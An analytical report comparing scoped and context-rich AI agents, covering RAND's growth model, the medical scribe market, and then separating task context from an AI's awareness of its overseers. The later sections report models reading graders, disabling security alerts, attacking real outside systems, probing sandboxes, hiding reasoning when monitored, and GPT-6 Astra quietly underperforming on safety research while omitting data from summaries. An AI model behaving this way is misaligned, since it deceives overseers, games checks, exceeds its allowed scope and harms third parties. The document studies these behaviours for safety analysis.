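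Stopping at the first layer that loses money can also be too hasty, because some layers are useful only together. An email that refers to "the terms we agreed in the spring proposal" doesn't help an agent that can't open the proposal. A few likely combinations are worth trying before a firm settles on a level of access, and again when a new model arrives. A stronger model may make better use of a large archive, or it may infer from the contract and customer records what an older model had to look up in the email.

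## Checking whether competition drives out scoped products

A company might decide that its renewals agent should read customer records but not staff email, and then find that nobody sells one that does this. Suppliers stop selling a scoped product when it has too few customers to cover the cost of maintaining it, even if it is still the best choice for some of those customers.

Competition on merit would drive out scoped products only if four conditions held across most of the market.

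| Condition | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Breadth has a large advantage | With the same model, a scoped tool with well-chosen inputs does about as well |
| Customers can see the advantage | Buyers who try both products can't tell which is better, or choose for other reasons |
| Rivals can supply the breadth | A data owner restricts what other companies' agents can read, or their connectors work badly |
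| Buyers don't bear offsetting losses | Buyers narrow an agent's access after a leak, or pay extra for limits |

The size of the advantage needed depends on price. In the invented renewals example, an agent with customer records produced $4 more value per renewal, after running costs, than one with only the contract. The scoped product can therefore win those customers only if the other supplier's markup is at least $4 per renewal higher. That could easily happen if the third condition fails, because the only company able to supply the broader context can charge a lot for it.

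A scoped product may also survive with a small share of its market. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a note-taking tool for doctors costs $6 million a year to maintain, and each doctor pays $50 a month more than it costs to serve them. The supplier breaks even with 10,000 doctors, which is 2% of a market of 500,000.

Scoped products could still disappear if some of the conditions failed. A supplier might include a context-rich agent free with software customers already have, or customers might overestimate the agent's advantage after a good sales demonstration. So a fall in sales of scoped products wouldn't prove that context-rich agents are better.

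### RAND's two worlds

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, estimates how much faster an advanced economy would grow with autonomous AI than with AI that only assists people. In "Tool World", AI makes human researchers more productive but can't replace anyone. In "Agent World", AI can do any worker's job at least as well as a person and can copy itself. Sytsma presents these as the extremes of what is possible, not as forecasts, and assumes that the agents are safe and that the economy adjusts to them smoothly.

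Economic output in the two worlds follows these equations:

Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

Y is output, K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. If agents doubled the effective workforce and nothing else changed, output would rise by about 57% (2^0.65 ≈ 1.57).

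The number of agents equals the stock of computing hardware times χ, the number of agents each unit of hardware can run. The economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of its output on this hardware, whose price falls by 15% a year. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, cheaper hardware also raises χ. This represents agents helping to make more agents.

Technology improves through research:

yearly change in A = λ × R × A^φ

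R is the effective number of researchers, λ sets the starting rate of progress, and φ is about 0.45. Because φ is below 1, progress gets harder as technology advances, and each time technology doubles, the same researchers produce a growth rate about a third lower. AI tools make each human researcher 1.1 to 1.9 times as productive. In Agent World, AI researchers join the human ones, and each does the work of 1 to 20 people.

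Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations from 2025 to 2045, drawing each uncertain value at random from its range. Growth averaged 5.8% a year in Agent World, 2.0% in Tool World and 1.8% with no AI. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average 3.55 times as large as Tool World's.

A few extreme simulations, in which Agent World ended up hundreds of times richer or more, raise that average a great deal. Median growth in Agent World was 4.6%, compared with 2.0% in Tool World. After twenty years at those rates, Agent World's economy would be about 1.65 times as large as Tool World's. This is still a big advantage, but less than half the headline figure.

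The result depends most on χ, then on hardware spending and how good agents are at research. Sytsma calls the range for χ, which spans a factor of a thousand, highly speculative. Growth also depends sharply on the share of researchers who are agents. Agent World grew only slightly faster than Tool World where that share was below a quarter, but where it was at least 90%, Agent World's annual growth rate was more than 25 percentage points higher by 2045.

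Tool World's AI is very weak because, in the equations, tools raise output only by speeding up research, a limit that has nothing to do with scope. A tool that saves an accountant an hour a day adds nothing directly to output, which helps explain why Tool World is only 3% richer in 2045 than a world without AI. The comparison therefore probably understates what tools can do.

The model also can't show whether agents would drive tools off the market, because it has no customers, prices or competing suppliers. The Agent World equation for research leaves out the help that human researchers get from tools, though a real economy could use both agents and tools. That omission may be why Tool World grew faster in about 2% of simulations, in which agents were few and inefficient.

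Sytsma's contrast, like Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents, is about autonomy, and the equations don't represent how much information an AI receives. The model is still somewhat relevant to context, since an AI that replaces a whole employee presumably needs much of the employee's knowledge. But it can't show how much of the extra growth would depend on what the employee knows, or whether several scoped agents could divide that knowledge between them.

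Sytsma also calculated how large Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be to make up for its slower growth. The answer ranged from 1.2 times 2025 output for a very cautious planner to 2.8 times for one with little aversion to risk. Sytsma considers this a fairly modest sacrifice if it prevents a catastrophe. But a hospital choosing software receives only a tiny part of society's growth and bears only a tiny part of its risk, so it will mostly compare products on what they do for the hospital.

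### Medical note-taking

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's note. It can work as a scoped tool, using only the recording and a template. Most large American hospitals keep patient records in a system from one of a few suppliers, the largest being Epic. Independent companies sold scribes to Epic's customers for several years before Epic released its own in February 2026, so this market is a fairly good test of how a narrow product competes with one from a company that holds far more context.

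Narrow products did very well at first. TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools* describes a study of more than 6,500 US hospitals, of which 42.4% used Epic. By June 2025, 62.6% of the Epic hospitals, or roughly 1,700, had adopted an AI scribe or a similar tool. Three products from other companies, DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor, accounted for more than 80% of the installations. Hospitals were clearly willing to pay for an AI that did one job, but these products had not yet competed with Epic's own scribe, which Epic didn't announce until August 2025.

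Abridge's revenue grew from about $6 million in 2023 to $60 million in 2024 and reached an annual rate of about $100 million by May 2025, according to estimates in Sacra's *Abridge vs Ambience vs Freed* (2025). The number of clinicians using it rose from about 8,000 to more than 60,000 over 18 months. Sacra puts the price at about $500 per clinician per month, but $100 million a year from 60,000 clinicians is only about $140 a month each. Either large customers get big discounts or many of those clinicians weren't yet paying.

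Sacra links this growth to partnerships with the records suppliers Epic and Athenahealth, which helped Abridge sell to their customers. Abridge's early success therefore shows that the maker of a scoped product can partner with the company that controls the records while that company has nothing similar to sell, not that it can do without that company.

Epic launched its AI scribe in 2026, and TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* (2026) reports that at least seven organisations were using it at launch. Epic reports that early users spent about 26% less time on notes after hours, but this figure doesn't compare its scribe with other companies' scribes.

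Diane Hunt, chief health information officer of Mount Nittany Health in Pennsylvania, had seen demonstrations of Epic's scribe and judged it comparable to existing scribes that connect to Epic. She still planned to use it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems explore Epic's AI scribe*, because she expected it to connect more closely with ordering and other parts of the records system. Only the price, which Epic hadn't yet revealed, could change her mind. Her hospital was paying Microsoft a couple of hundred dollars per clinician per month for its current scribe.

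Hunt was choosing access to records and the ability to act on them, most of which was still to come, rather than a better model. Epic has said that its scribe uses some of Microsoft's technology, so the difference in models may be small. PitchBook (2025) warned in an analyst's note that Epic's claims of seamless integration "have long been overstated", even for older parts of its system. If that is right, customers may be paying for an advantage that doesn't exist yet.

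Other buyers seem to lean the same way. Redesign Health found that 71% of health systems have an "Epic-first" policy for buying AI, according to the trade publication HIT Consultant. Epic told a conference in March 2026 that more than 85% of its customers used its AI in some form, according to TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*. But a hospital that uses Epic to summarise charts and Abridge to write notes would count towards that 85%, so the figure doesn't measure how many scribes Epic has replaced.

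Abridge hasn't collapsed. The recruitment site Simplify, which isn't an ideal source for this, says that its customers grew from over 200 health systems in October 2025 to over 300 in June 2026. It also says that the US Department of Veterans Affairs chose Abridge in September for a five-year contract with two suppliers, capped at $775.7 million. (A cap is the most the department can spend, and Abridge may receive much less.)

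Over the same period, however, Abridge expanded beyond scribing. It moved into insurance claims and nursing in June 2026, according to *Abridge Unveils AI-Native Clinician Intelligence Platform with Enterprise-Wide Northwestern Medicine Rollout* (Pennic, 2026). It also has an agent that answers clinicians' questions using the patient's chart. Futurum's *Abridge Brings Clinical AI to Every Clinician, Not Just Early Adopters* (2026) reports that more than 300 health systems adopted the agent within about four months of its April launch, that more than half of eligible clinicians used it each month, and that queries per clinician tripled in two months.

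The number of health systems with the agent is about the same as Abridge's total number of customers, so Abridge may have added it to existing contracts. The usage figures are better evidence of demand because clinicians choose whether to ask the agent questions. These figures suggest that many clinicians want an AI that can read the chart, but they don't show how much a hospital would pay for this or whether clinicians would stop using a scribe that lacked it.

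Hospitals also change scribes for reasons other than context. Rome Health, in upstate New York, replaced its old scribe with one from Heidi, an independent company. In TechTarget's *How health systems are winning over late adopters of AI scribes* (2026), Rome Health's chief medical information officer, Michael Attilio, says the old product offered little more than switches such as "paragraphs or bullets". Heidi accepted any instructions, so clinicians could make notes look the way they wanted, and more of them used it. Attilio sits on Heidi's customer advisory board and was speaking at an event in its offices, so he is not a neutral source, but his reason for switching was unrelated to access to more records.

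Hospitals seem to have bought independent scribes because they were available and connected to the records system, and some now prefer Epic's because Epic controls that system. There isn't yet good evidence that Epic's scribe writes better notes, costs less or has driven any competitor out of the market.

Comparing renewal rates at Epic's customers and other hospitals would be a better test, because only Epic's customers can easily switch to its scribe. Suppose that after Epic's launch the share of hospitals renewing an independent scribe fell from 95% to 75% among Epic's customers, and from 95% to 90% elsewhere. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, Epic's entry lowered the renewal rate among its customers by about 15 percentage points. To find out how much of that drop was due to context, researchers would also need to know what each hospital paid and whether it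 used Epic's extra connections.

### The market for patient records

Once customers depend on a very broad product, a few vendors can hold most of the market, as they do in hospital records systems. In 2025, Epic held 43.7% of the US market for acute care hospitals, Oracle Health 21.9% and MEDITECH 14.7%, according to figures from the research firm KLAS cited in TechTarget's *Health systems delay EHR purchases amid uncertainty, rising AI investment* (2026). Epic gained a net 77 hospitals that year and Oracle lost a net 56.

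Oracle and Epic hold much the same kind of information about their customers' patients, so breadth of context doesn't easily explain the difference. KLAS instead points to layoffs and repeated changes of direction at Oracle. Hospitals that chose Epic often mentioned easier data exchange with nearby hospitals that also use Epic, along with standardisation and a good relationship with the supplier.

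In a KLAS survey, nearly a third of Oracle customers said Oracle's system wasn't part of their long-term plans. Another third said they might leave, or wanted to but couldn't. So a supplier can keep many customers who don't think its product is the best. MEDITECH kept 84% of the customers who moved off its older systems in 2025, but that figure alone doesn't show how many stayed because they liked the new system rather than because leaving was too hard.

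Both records suppliers are now building agents that use their data. Oracle's can summarise a patient's history and suggest billing codes, according to TechTarget's *Oracle Health upgrades AI agent with coding, charting features*. A hospital that can't leave Oracle may well end up using Oracle's agent without really choosing it, and an adoption chart would still count the hospital as a customer for context-rich AI.

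Control of data probably matters much less for coding tools. A repository is mostly text files that the customer can copy, so the customer can let a rival's agent read it within minutes. If scoped coding tools lose customers, better models, lower prices and convenience are more likely explanations. Customer service is in between, because companies such as Salesforce both store the support cases and sell agents that answer them.

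### What pushes products to broaden, and what holds them back

One advantage of a broad product is that its supplier can reuse context across jobs. Suppose that connecting an AI product to a hospital's records costs $200,000, and setting it up for each job costs another $20,000. Five suppliers that each connect separately and do one job would cost $1.1 million in total, while one supplier doing all five jobs would cost $300,000. This helps explain why a scribe company that already has access to patients' charts moves into claims and nursing.

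But the saving comes from sharing the connection, which the hospital could build itself. Five scoped tools could then use it for the same $300,000, each with permission to read only what its job requires. A company that expects to buy many AI products has a good reason to own its connectors.

Switching costs can protect either kind of product. Suppose a rival scribe would save a hospital with 1,000 clinicians $50 per clinician per month, or $600,000 a year. If each clinician spent four hours learning it, at $200 an hour, the training would cost $800,000, and the hospital would need 16 months to recover that. Becker's Hospital Review found that some hospitals couldn't switch to Epic's scribe because they had contracts with other suppliers. Independent scribes' sales in 2026 may therefore make their position look safer than it is.

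The owner of the data can also connect its own agent first, bundle the agent with software the customer already needs, and use records that nobody else has. Epic's database, Cosmos, holds anonymised data on 320 million patients. TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* describes a feature that uses Cosmos to show doctors which treatments worked for similar patients. An independent company would struggle to copy this feature, but an AI that only has to write up an appointment would gain very little from those records.

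Liability tends to limit what an agent may do more than what it may read. Oracle's agent can read a patient's whole chart, but a clinician has to confirm its billing codes and sign its notes. Someone at the hospital is then responsible for each decision, and the AI still has nearly all the context. Privacy rules are a more direct reason for narrow scope, because they can restrict which records a system may open.

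Purchasing procedures can also favour scoped tools. The number of hospitals that decided to buy a new records system fell by 40% in 2025, and KLAS found that hospitals preferred investments with quicker returns, including AI tools. It is easier for a hospital to try a scribe in one department and cancel it if it doesn't work than to do the same with a new records system. But a hospital can adopt a broad agent from its existing records supplier without replacing the system, which is one reason Epic is such a dangerous competitor for independent scribes.

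Scoped tools can also be cheaper and more predictable. A small clinic that only wants notes gains little from an agent that handles insurance claims. Attilio says that doctors who are slow to adopt AI "just want it to work", and that some prefer a ready-made template to a tool they have to set up. These doctors want a simple job done the same way every time. A broad product can do that too, but the clinic has to decide whether the rest of it is worth paying for.

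### Microsoft's case for limits

In autumn 2026, Microsoft argued publicly for tighter limits on what AI may do. It did so despite having a commercial interest in promoting access to context, since it sells AI that draws on a company's email, meetings and files.

On 14 September, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the models it develops. The models must accept correction and shutdown, stay within the scope people have authorised, and never give themselves more access. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that they should also follow the principle of minimum privilege, using only the access a task needs. If a model can't finish a task without breaking the code, it should fail the task. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* describes this as accepting a narrower system in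 exchange for control.

Microsoft hadn't yet used its draft code of conduct in training. It opened a six-week consultation and planned a revised version for late 2026, which would guide models from 2027, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026). The draft is therefore evidence of what Microsoft wants to promise customers, but not of how its products behave.

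On 10 October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published an essay that compared AI models to employees who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. He argued that companies should assume a model is compromised and build controls around it, which he summed up as separating "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) lists his seven principles. One is that the company, never the model, should decide what the model can access and do. Others are that a different model or mechanism should check important recommendations, that every meaningful action should leave a record, and that an authorised person should be able to stop a model in the middle of a task.

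Neither document recommends giving AI less context overall. The minimum-privilege rule comes closest, but how much it restricts depends on the task. An AI correcting one invoice needs very little access, while one preparing an executive for a week of meetings could follow the rule and still read thousands of messages. Nadella complains that companies give poorly understood models access to their most sensitive data, but he mainly recommends better control of that access. Clubic's *l'IA ne doit pas rester une boite noire* explains that companies already know how to handle insider risks by checking identities, limiting privileges, logging activity and keeping systems apart. They apply these controls to employees who know a great deal about the business.

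Microsoft probably wouldn't have made limits so prominent if it thought customers disliked them, so this is some evidence of demand. But it may have had other reasons. NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* notes that the essay followed several incidents in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI acted in unintended ways, including hacking other companies' websites. Microsoft also supplies AI infrastructure to businesses and would benefit if they bought several models and a separate layer of controls. It would be stronger evidence if customers paid more for a product with these limits, or rejected an otherwise better one that lacked them.

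If such customers exist, many of them might be happy with a context-rich agent that has narrow permissions and a stop button. That would help keep agents under control, but it wouldn't help sales of tools that see only one task much.

### When a scoped product becomes a feature

Suppose every hospital that uses Epic cancels its independent AI scribe and switches to Epic's. Sales of independent scribes, one type of scoped product, would fall sharply, but doctors would still use AI to turn conversations into notes. Abridge's expansion could have a similar effect without any customer leaving, because the company would no longer sell only a scribe. Many of its customers might still use the product only as a scribe.

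Whether the AI that writes the note is still scoped depends on how the supplier builds the feature. Epic could send a model only the recording, the template and a few facts about the patient, or it could use one assistant that has access to the whole chart throughout the appointment. Corey Miller, a vice president at Epic, describes a future version of its scribe that shows a blood pressure graph when a patient mentions hypertension and checks which medication changes the insurer would cover. Both designs could produce the same note, and market share figures wouldn't distinguish between them. A hospital that cares about the difference should ask what information the model receives each time it runs, and whether an administrator can reduce it.

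A customer can also build a scoped tool on a general-purpose model. As long as AI companies sell access to their models through an API, a hospital can get a simple note-taker even if every finished product on the market has become a broad assistant. The hospital would have to pay to build and maintain the software around the model.

Buyers of scoped tools would be much worse off if AI companies offered their best models only inside broad agents, or charged far more for using them separately. A hospital that wanted a scoped tool would then have to accept a weaker model, and the difference in quality would matter more than the number of scoped products still on sale.

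## Separating task context from the AI's awareness of itself and its overseers

A hospital reviewing what information its note-writing model receives has to decide which kinds are cause for concern. A model that reads a patient's whole chart has a lot of context, but the chart doesn't describe who reviews the model's notes or how its supplier tests new versions. The commercial argument for context-rich agents concerns information about the work, while the safety argument for scoped tools concerns information about the AI and its overseers. The two arguments conflict only if an agent that learns about the work also learns about the people and systems that monitor it.

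### Four kinds of fact

An agent might know about its work, its own permissions and limits, whether somebody is testing it, and how overseers watch and correct it. The table sorts what two agents might know into these four categories, using the coding agent that changes the refund rule and a hypothetical accounts agent that pays the same company's suppliers.

| Kind of fact | Coding agent | Accounts agent | Does the job need it? |
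|---|---|---|---|
| The work | The refund function, the tax report, the auditor's complaint about rounding | Invoices, purchase orders, agreed prices | Yes |
| Permissions and limits | It may edit the billing module but not release it to customers | It may pay up to $5,000, and a manager must approve anything larger | Yes |
| Testing | Whether somebody built this repository to see how an AI behaves | Whether somebody planted this invoice to see if an AI would pay it | No |
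| Oversight | Which changes a second model screens, and what sets off an alarm | Which payments an auditor will recheck, and what would make staff shut the agent down | Very little, beyond how to ask for help and obey an order to stop |

Some facts belong in more than one row. The $5,000 rule both limits the agent and describes how a manager oversees it. The agent needs to know this rule, because otherwise its large payments would keep being sent back. It doesn't need to know that an auditor also rechecks some of the smaller payments. A good way to decide such cases is to ask whether an honest agent would do the job better if it knew the fact.

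The word "test" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the environment or to an evaluation of the agent. Before a coding agent deletes anything, it needs to know whether it is connected to the live billing database or a practice copy. That is a fact about the database, and somebody might use a practice copy for ordinary work. But an agent working on a copy with no real customers may take this as a hint that somebody is testing the agent as well.

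In accounts work, task context is hard to separate from information about oversight because so much of the job is checking other people's work. A finance manual may explain who approves what, how auditors choose their samples and how to report suspected fraud. Companies wrote most of these rules for human clerks, but if an agent's payments go through the same controls, the manual also describes the agent's overseers.

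### The case for keeping them apart

An accounts agent could read every invoice the company has ever received and learn nothing about how people monitor it. More context of this kind might help the agent spot a duplicate charge but wouldn't reveal who reads its logs or anything else about its overseers.

People can also monitor an agent without telling it about the monitor. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines a system's *monitorability* as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The definition does not require the agent to have any information about the monitor. For example, Claude Tag's proxy sits outside the sandbox, and the agent can do its job without reading the proxy's documentation.

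The economic argument doesn't apply to this information either. Customers pay for context because it improves the work. Knowing which of its changes a human will review won't help an agent calculate refunds, so a supplier should be able to withhold such facts without losing sales.

Separation still takes effort, because somebody has to go through the files and decide what the agent may open, and connecting the whole archive is quicker. Information about oversight could therefore reach agents even though no customer wants that, much as the furniture makers in Carlsmith's example produce flammable tables because flammable wood is cheaper. Products that limit an agent's memory to one channel reduce the work, since the people who monitor the agent can talk elsewhere.

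### When the files describe the oversight

A coding agent with access to a whole repository may find the settings that determine which changes need review, the script that records its commands, and the list of events that alert the security team. It has a legitimate reason to open some of these files, because anyone who changes the billing module has to keep the automatic checks working. An accounts agent is less likely to find this kind of information, but it may see messages in which the finance team discussed how many of its payments to recheck.

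Some models look for the code that grades them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied *checkpoints*, versions that OpenAI saved partway through training its o3 model. In one example, which the researchers picked for its clarity, a checkpoint found a hidden file called grader.py in its workspace, then added unrelated text-handling code to its answer because the file checked for it. On some tests, checkpoints searched for or read the grader in up to a third of attempts.

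An agent can also interfere with its oversight unintentionally. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a case at OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include the notifications that security staff relied on, so it turned them off. Letting an agent disable its own alarms is a worse mistake than letting it read how they work.

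This route matters most at AI companies, whose repositories may contain the monitoring system itself. At a company that sells subscriptions, most of the information about the AI and its overseers is probably in a few folders and channels.

### What a model can infer

An agent can draw conclusions about its oversight even when the documents describing it are withheld. If payments to new suppliers always take an hour and all others take seconds, the agent can work out that somebody checks new suppliers. A tool that handles one invoice and retains nothing will see fewer of these patterns than an agent that keeps notes for months, which is a safety advantage of narrow scope.

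Models can also infer that they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's fixed tests, its monitoring during training and use, and its adversarial audits. According to Infobae, OpenAI finds that each generation of models gets better at noticing synthetic data, inconsistent replies from tools, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behaviour. A model can detect even a simulation built from real, anonymised conversations if the simulated tools contradict one another.

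The inference can be badly wrong. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by UK AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, through software they might use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often concluded that its targets were simulated too, and gave invalid reasons. They found similar results in models from other companies. A model that suspects a test too readily may therefore do harm it would have avoided by taking the situation at face value.

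### What training has already supplied

A scoped tool with a single refund function runs on a model that was trained on a great deal of text about AI. In reinforcement learning, the model also produced huge numbers of answers for an automatic grader to score. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding about Claude Opus 4.8 on training tasks whose prompts did not mention grading. In around 5% of the episodes sampled, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness, though the model never wrote about a grader.

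In their own experiment, they measured how *reward-seeking* a model is, meaning how much its beliefs about its grader change its behaviour. They trained two copies of the same model on invented memos, news articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. This conflict matters because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may assume that everyone else wants it too.

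Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. Among copies of a late checkpoint, the one trained to believe that the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing rather than honesty multiplied the odds of breaking the promise (the chance of breaking it divided by the chance of keeping it) by about 68 for the late checkpoint and about 2 for the early one.

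The researchers also tried the method on trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the o3 checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents described conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little. Training therefore seems to have increased the grader's influence specifically. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and by 86 points after training that taught it to cheat on tests.

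These results aren't evidence about workplace access, because the models didn't learn about the grader from a company's files or a connector. A customer who gave the late checkpoint only a refund function would get a model with the same tendency. The evidence about training is also limited, since Højmark and colleagues tested only coding settings, and the o3 checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so they aren't what customers use. Still, if training makes a model attend to its grader, the developer has to fix that, because a customer can't fix it by restricting the model's access to files.

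### Do narrow tests keep a model unaware?

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) measures this kind of knowledge. Its Stages part tests whether a model can infer the circumstances it is operating in. *AwarenessBench* (2026) adapts that part into 1,200 multiple-choice questions about whether the model is in training, evaluation or deployment. Each question contains all the clues, so a model can answer without access to any organisation's records.

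Those questions measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked. It is more worrying if a model suspects a test without being asked. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that this happened at rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model that had gone through more reinforcement learning. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Institute for Security and Technology) cites Anthropic's finding that in about 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested.

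The direction of these numbers is hard to dispute, though it would be a mistake to fit a trend line to them, because the tests and the signs that researchers count differ. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

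A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and a cautious model could do this every time without being able to tell tests from ordinary work. So the 29% figure shows that Mythos Preview considers the possibility fairly often, but not how well it recognises tests. To measure that, researchers also need to know how often it considers the possibility during ordinary work.

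In November 2026, the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen ran six models through a safety test about respecting warnings and compared the results with roughly similar real cases from Codex, according to Infobae. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

This counts against the idea that less context means less awareness. A test scenario usually contains a few invented files, while real work comes with years of clutter. If a lack of company information kept models unaware, they should have been less suspicious in the test, but they were far more suspicious. A scoped tool's task, such as one tidy function with a set of answers to check against, may look more like a test to the model than a messy repository does. That is a plausible explanation for the gap, though nobody has shown it for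 scoped tools in particular.

How often people test a model affects how reliable its suspicion of a test is. Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 70% of tests and 14% of ordinary tasks, both within the ranges that Hsu and Arnesen found. If half its tasks were tests, its suspicion would be right five times out of six. If a company staged one test in every thousand tasks, the suspicion would be right about once in 200 times, so a model that acted on it would nearly always be making a mistake.

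Suspecting a test also doesn't reliably make models behave better. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The model's guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more. When it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions, perhaps because it then took the warnings for a trick. Hobbhahn reports the opposite pattern for covert misbehaviour, which became more common when researchers removed test awareness and less common when they added it.

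### A fact about purpose

An agent usually needs to know what a task is for. If the programmer says that the refund change is meant to satisfy an auditor, the agent can settle a dozen small questions without asking her. Purpose is therefore task context, but an OpenAI study from November 2026 shows how it can also affect oversight, even though the two seem unrelated.

When OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Astra for safety research, they noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. They built pairs of coding tasks to find out whether the safety topic was the cause. Both tasks in a pair used code with the same technical content, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. They differed only in their variable and function names, comments and documentation, which made one look like AI safety research and the other like research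 on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both.

Open refusals explain little of the gap. Without them the gap was still 5 points, and it was 4.7 points after the researchers also removed the runs where Astra's reasoning stated an intention to hold back help. It shrank to 0.75 points only when they removed every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. This suggests that doubt is involved but doesn't establish it, because the tasks that provoke doubts may also differ in other ways.

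Some of this conduct misled the people who supervise AI. A researcher asked Astra to export data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary. In employees' everyday use, Astra explicitly decided in its reasoning to withhold help without saying so in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. These rates are low, but they count only the cases where Astra put the decision into words.

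OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to hinder safety research as part of a plan. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes Marcus Williams, who describes the experiments and offers a simpler explanation, that the model finds such tasks "sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse outright. Telling the model to be careful widened the performance gap by half, which fits his explanation. Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda, also quoted there, replies that a well-aligned model would have told the user it didn't want to help. Nanda seems right, and the damage to the research is the same whatever the model's motive.

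The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also found that, on certain tests, one of the graders used in that training scored quiet underperformance higher than an open refusal or a complete job, but couldn't establish that this grader was the cause.

The framing result is a problem for both sides of the argument about scope. Names and comments in the code were enough to prompt Astra's behaviour, even without a message archive or a description of its monitors, and a scoped tool would normally receive those names and comments too. Replacing every telling name with a neutral one would make the code harder to work on, and a capable model might still recognise a program that counts how often a monitor catches an agent. Withholding every fact about oversight wouldn't have prevented this behaviour, because Astra could react to the subject of the work itself.

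The accounts agent is unlikely to have this problem when processing invoices for printer paper. It might have it when the work raises ethical doubts, such as collecting debts from people who can't pay, but OpenAI's experiment doesn't cover that.

### Self-knowledge that makes an agent safer

An AI agent needs some information about its own situation, because it can't respect limits it doesn't know about. Anthropic's Siren test gives Claude routine tasks in deliberately weak sandboxes and leaves something useful just outside. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), recent Claude models looked or reached outside the sandbox in 21–32% of scenarios. When their instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less. Anthropic built the scenarios to be tempting, so neither rate is an estimate for ordinary work.

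Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* describes a similar result for GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI found that Astra completed an attack on outside parties in 29.2% of runs in simulated cybersecurity tasks. It did so much less often when the testers added that anything not specifically listed was out of scope.

False information about the agent's situation can be worse than none. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A company that tells its accounts agent that a task is only practice should be certain that no real payments can go through.

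An agent also needs a way to ask for help, although it may not need to know who answers. In the handoff experiments by Sun and colleagues, models followed a rule about missing approvals even when they weren't given the name of the person who could approve. An accounts agent could send its questions to an address called "payments help" without knowing which manager reads them.

It is less clear whether to tell an agent that somebody is watching. Financial Express reports that Astra sometimes wrote down much less of its reasoning when OpenAI told it that people were monitoring that reasoning. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote down no reasoning, so a monitor would have had only its actions to examine. But Hobbhahn's finding suggests that a model may misbehave less when it believes it is being observed. A company that mainly wants good conduct might therefore tell the agent in general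 terms that it checks the agent's work, while a researcher who wants to know how the agent behaves when nobody checks has reason not to. Neither has any reason to describe the checks in detail.

### Holding a fact and using it

Strategic awareness, in Carlsmith's sense, depends on what an AI uses when it plans, whereas situational awareness depends only on what it knows. For example, an accounts agent might know the company's audit policy but never use it when planning how to pay an invoice.

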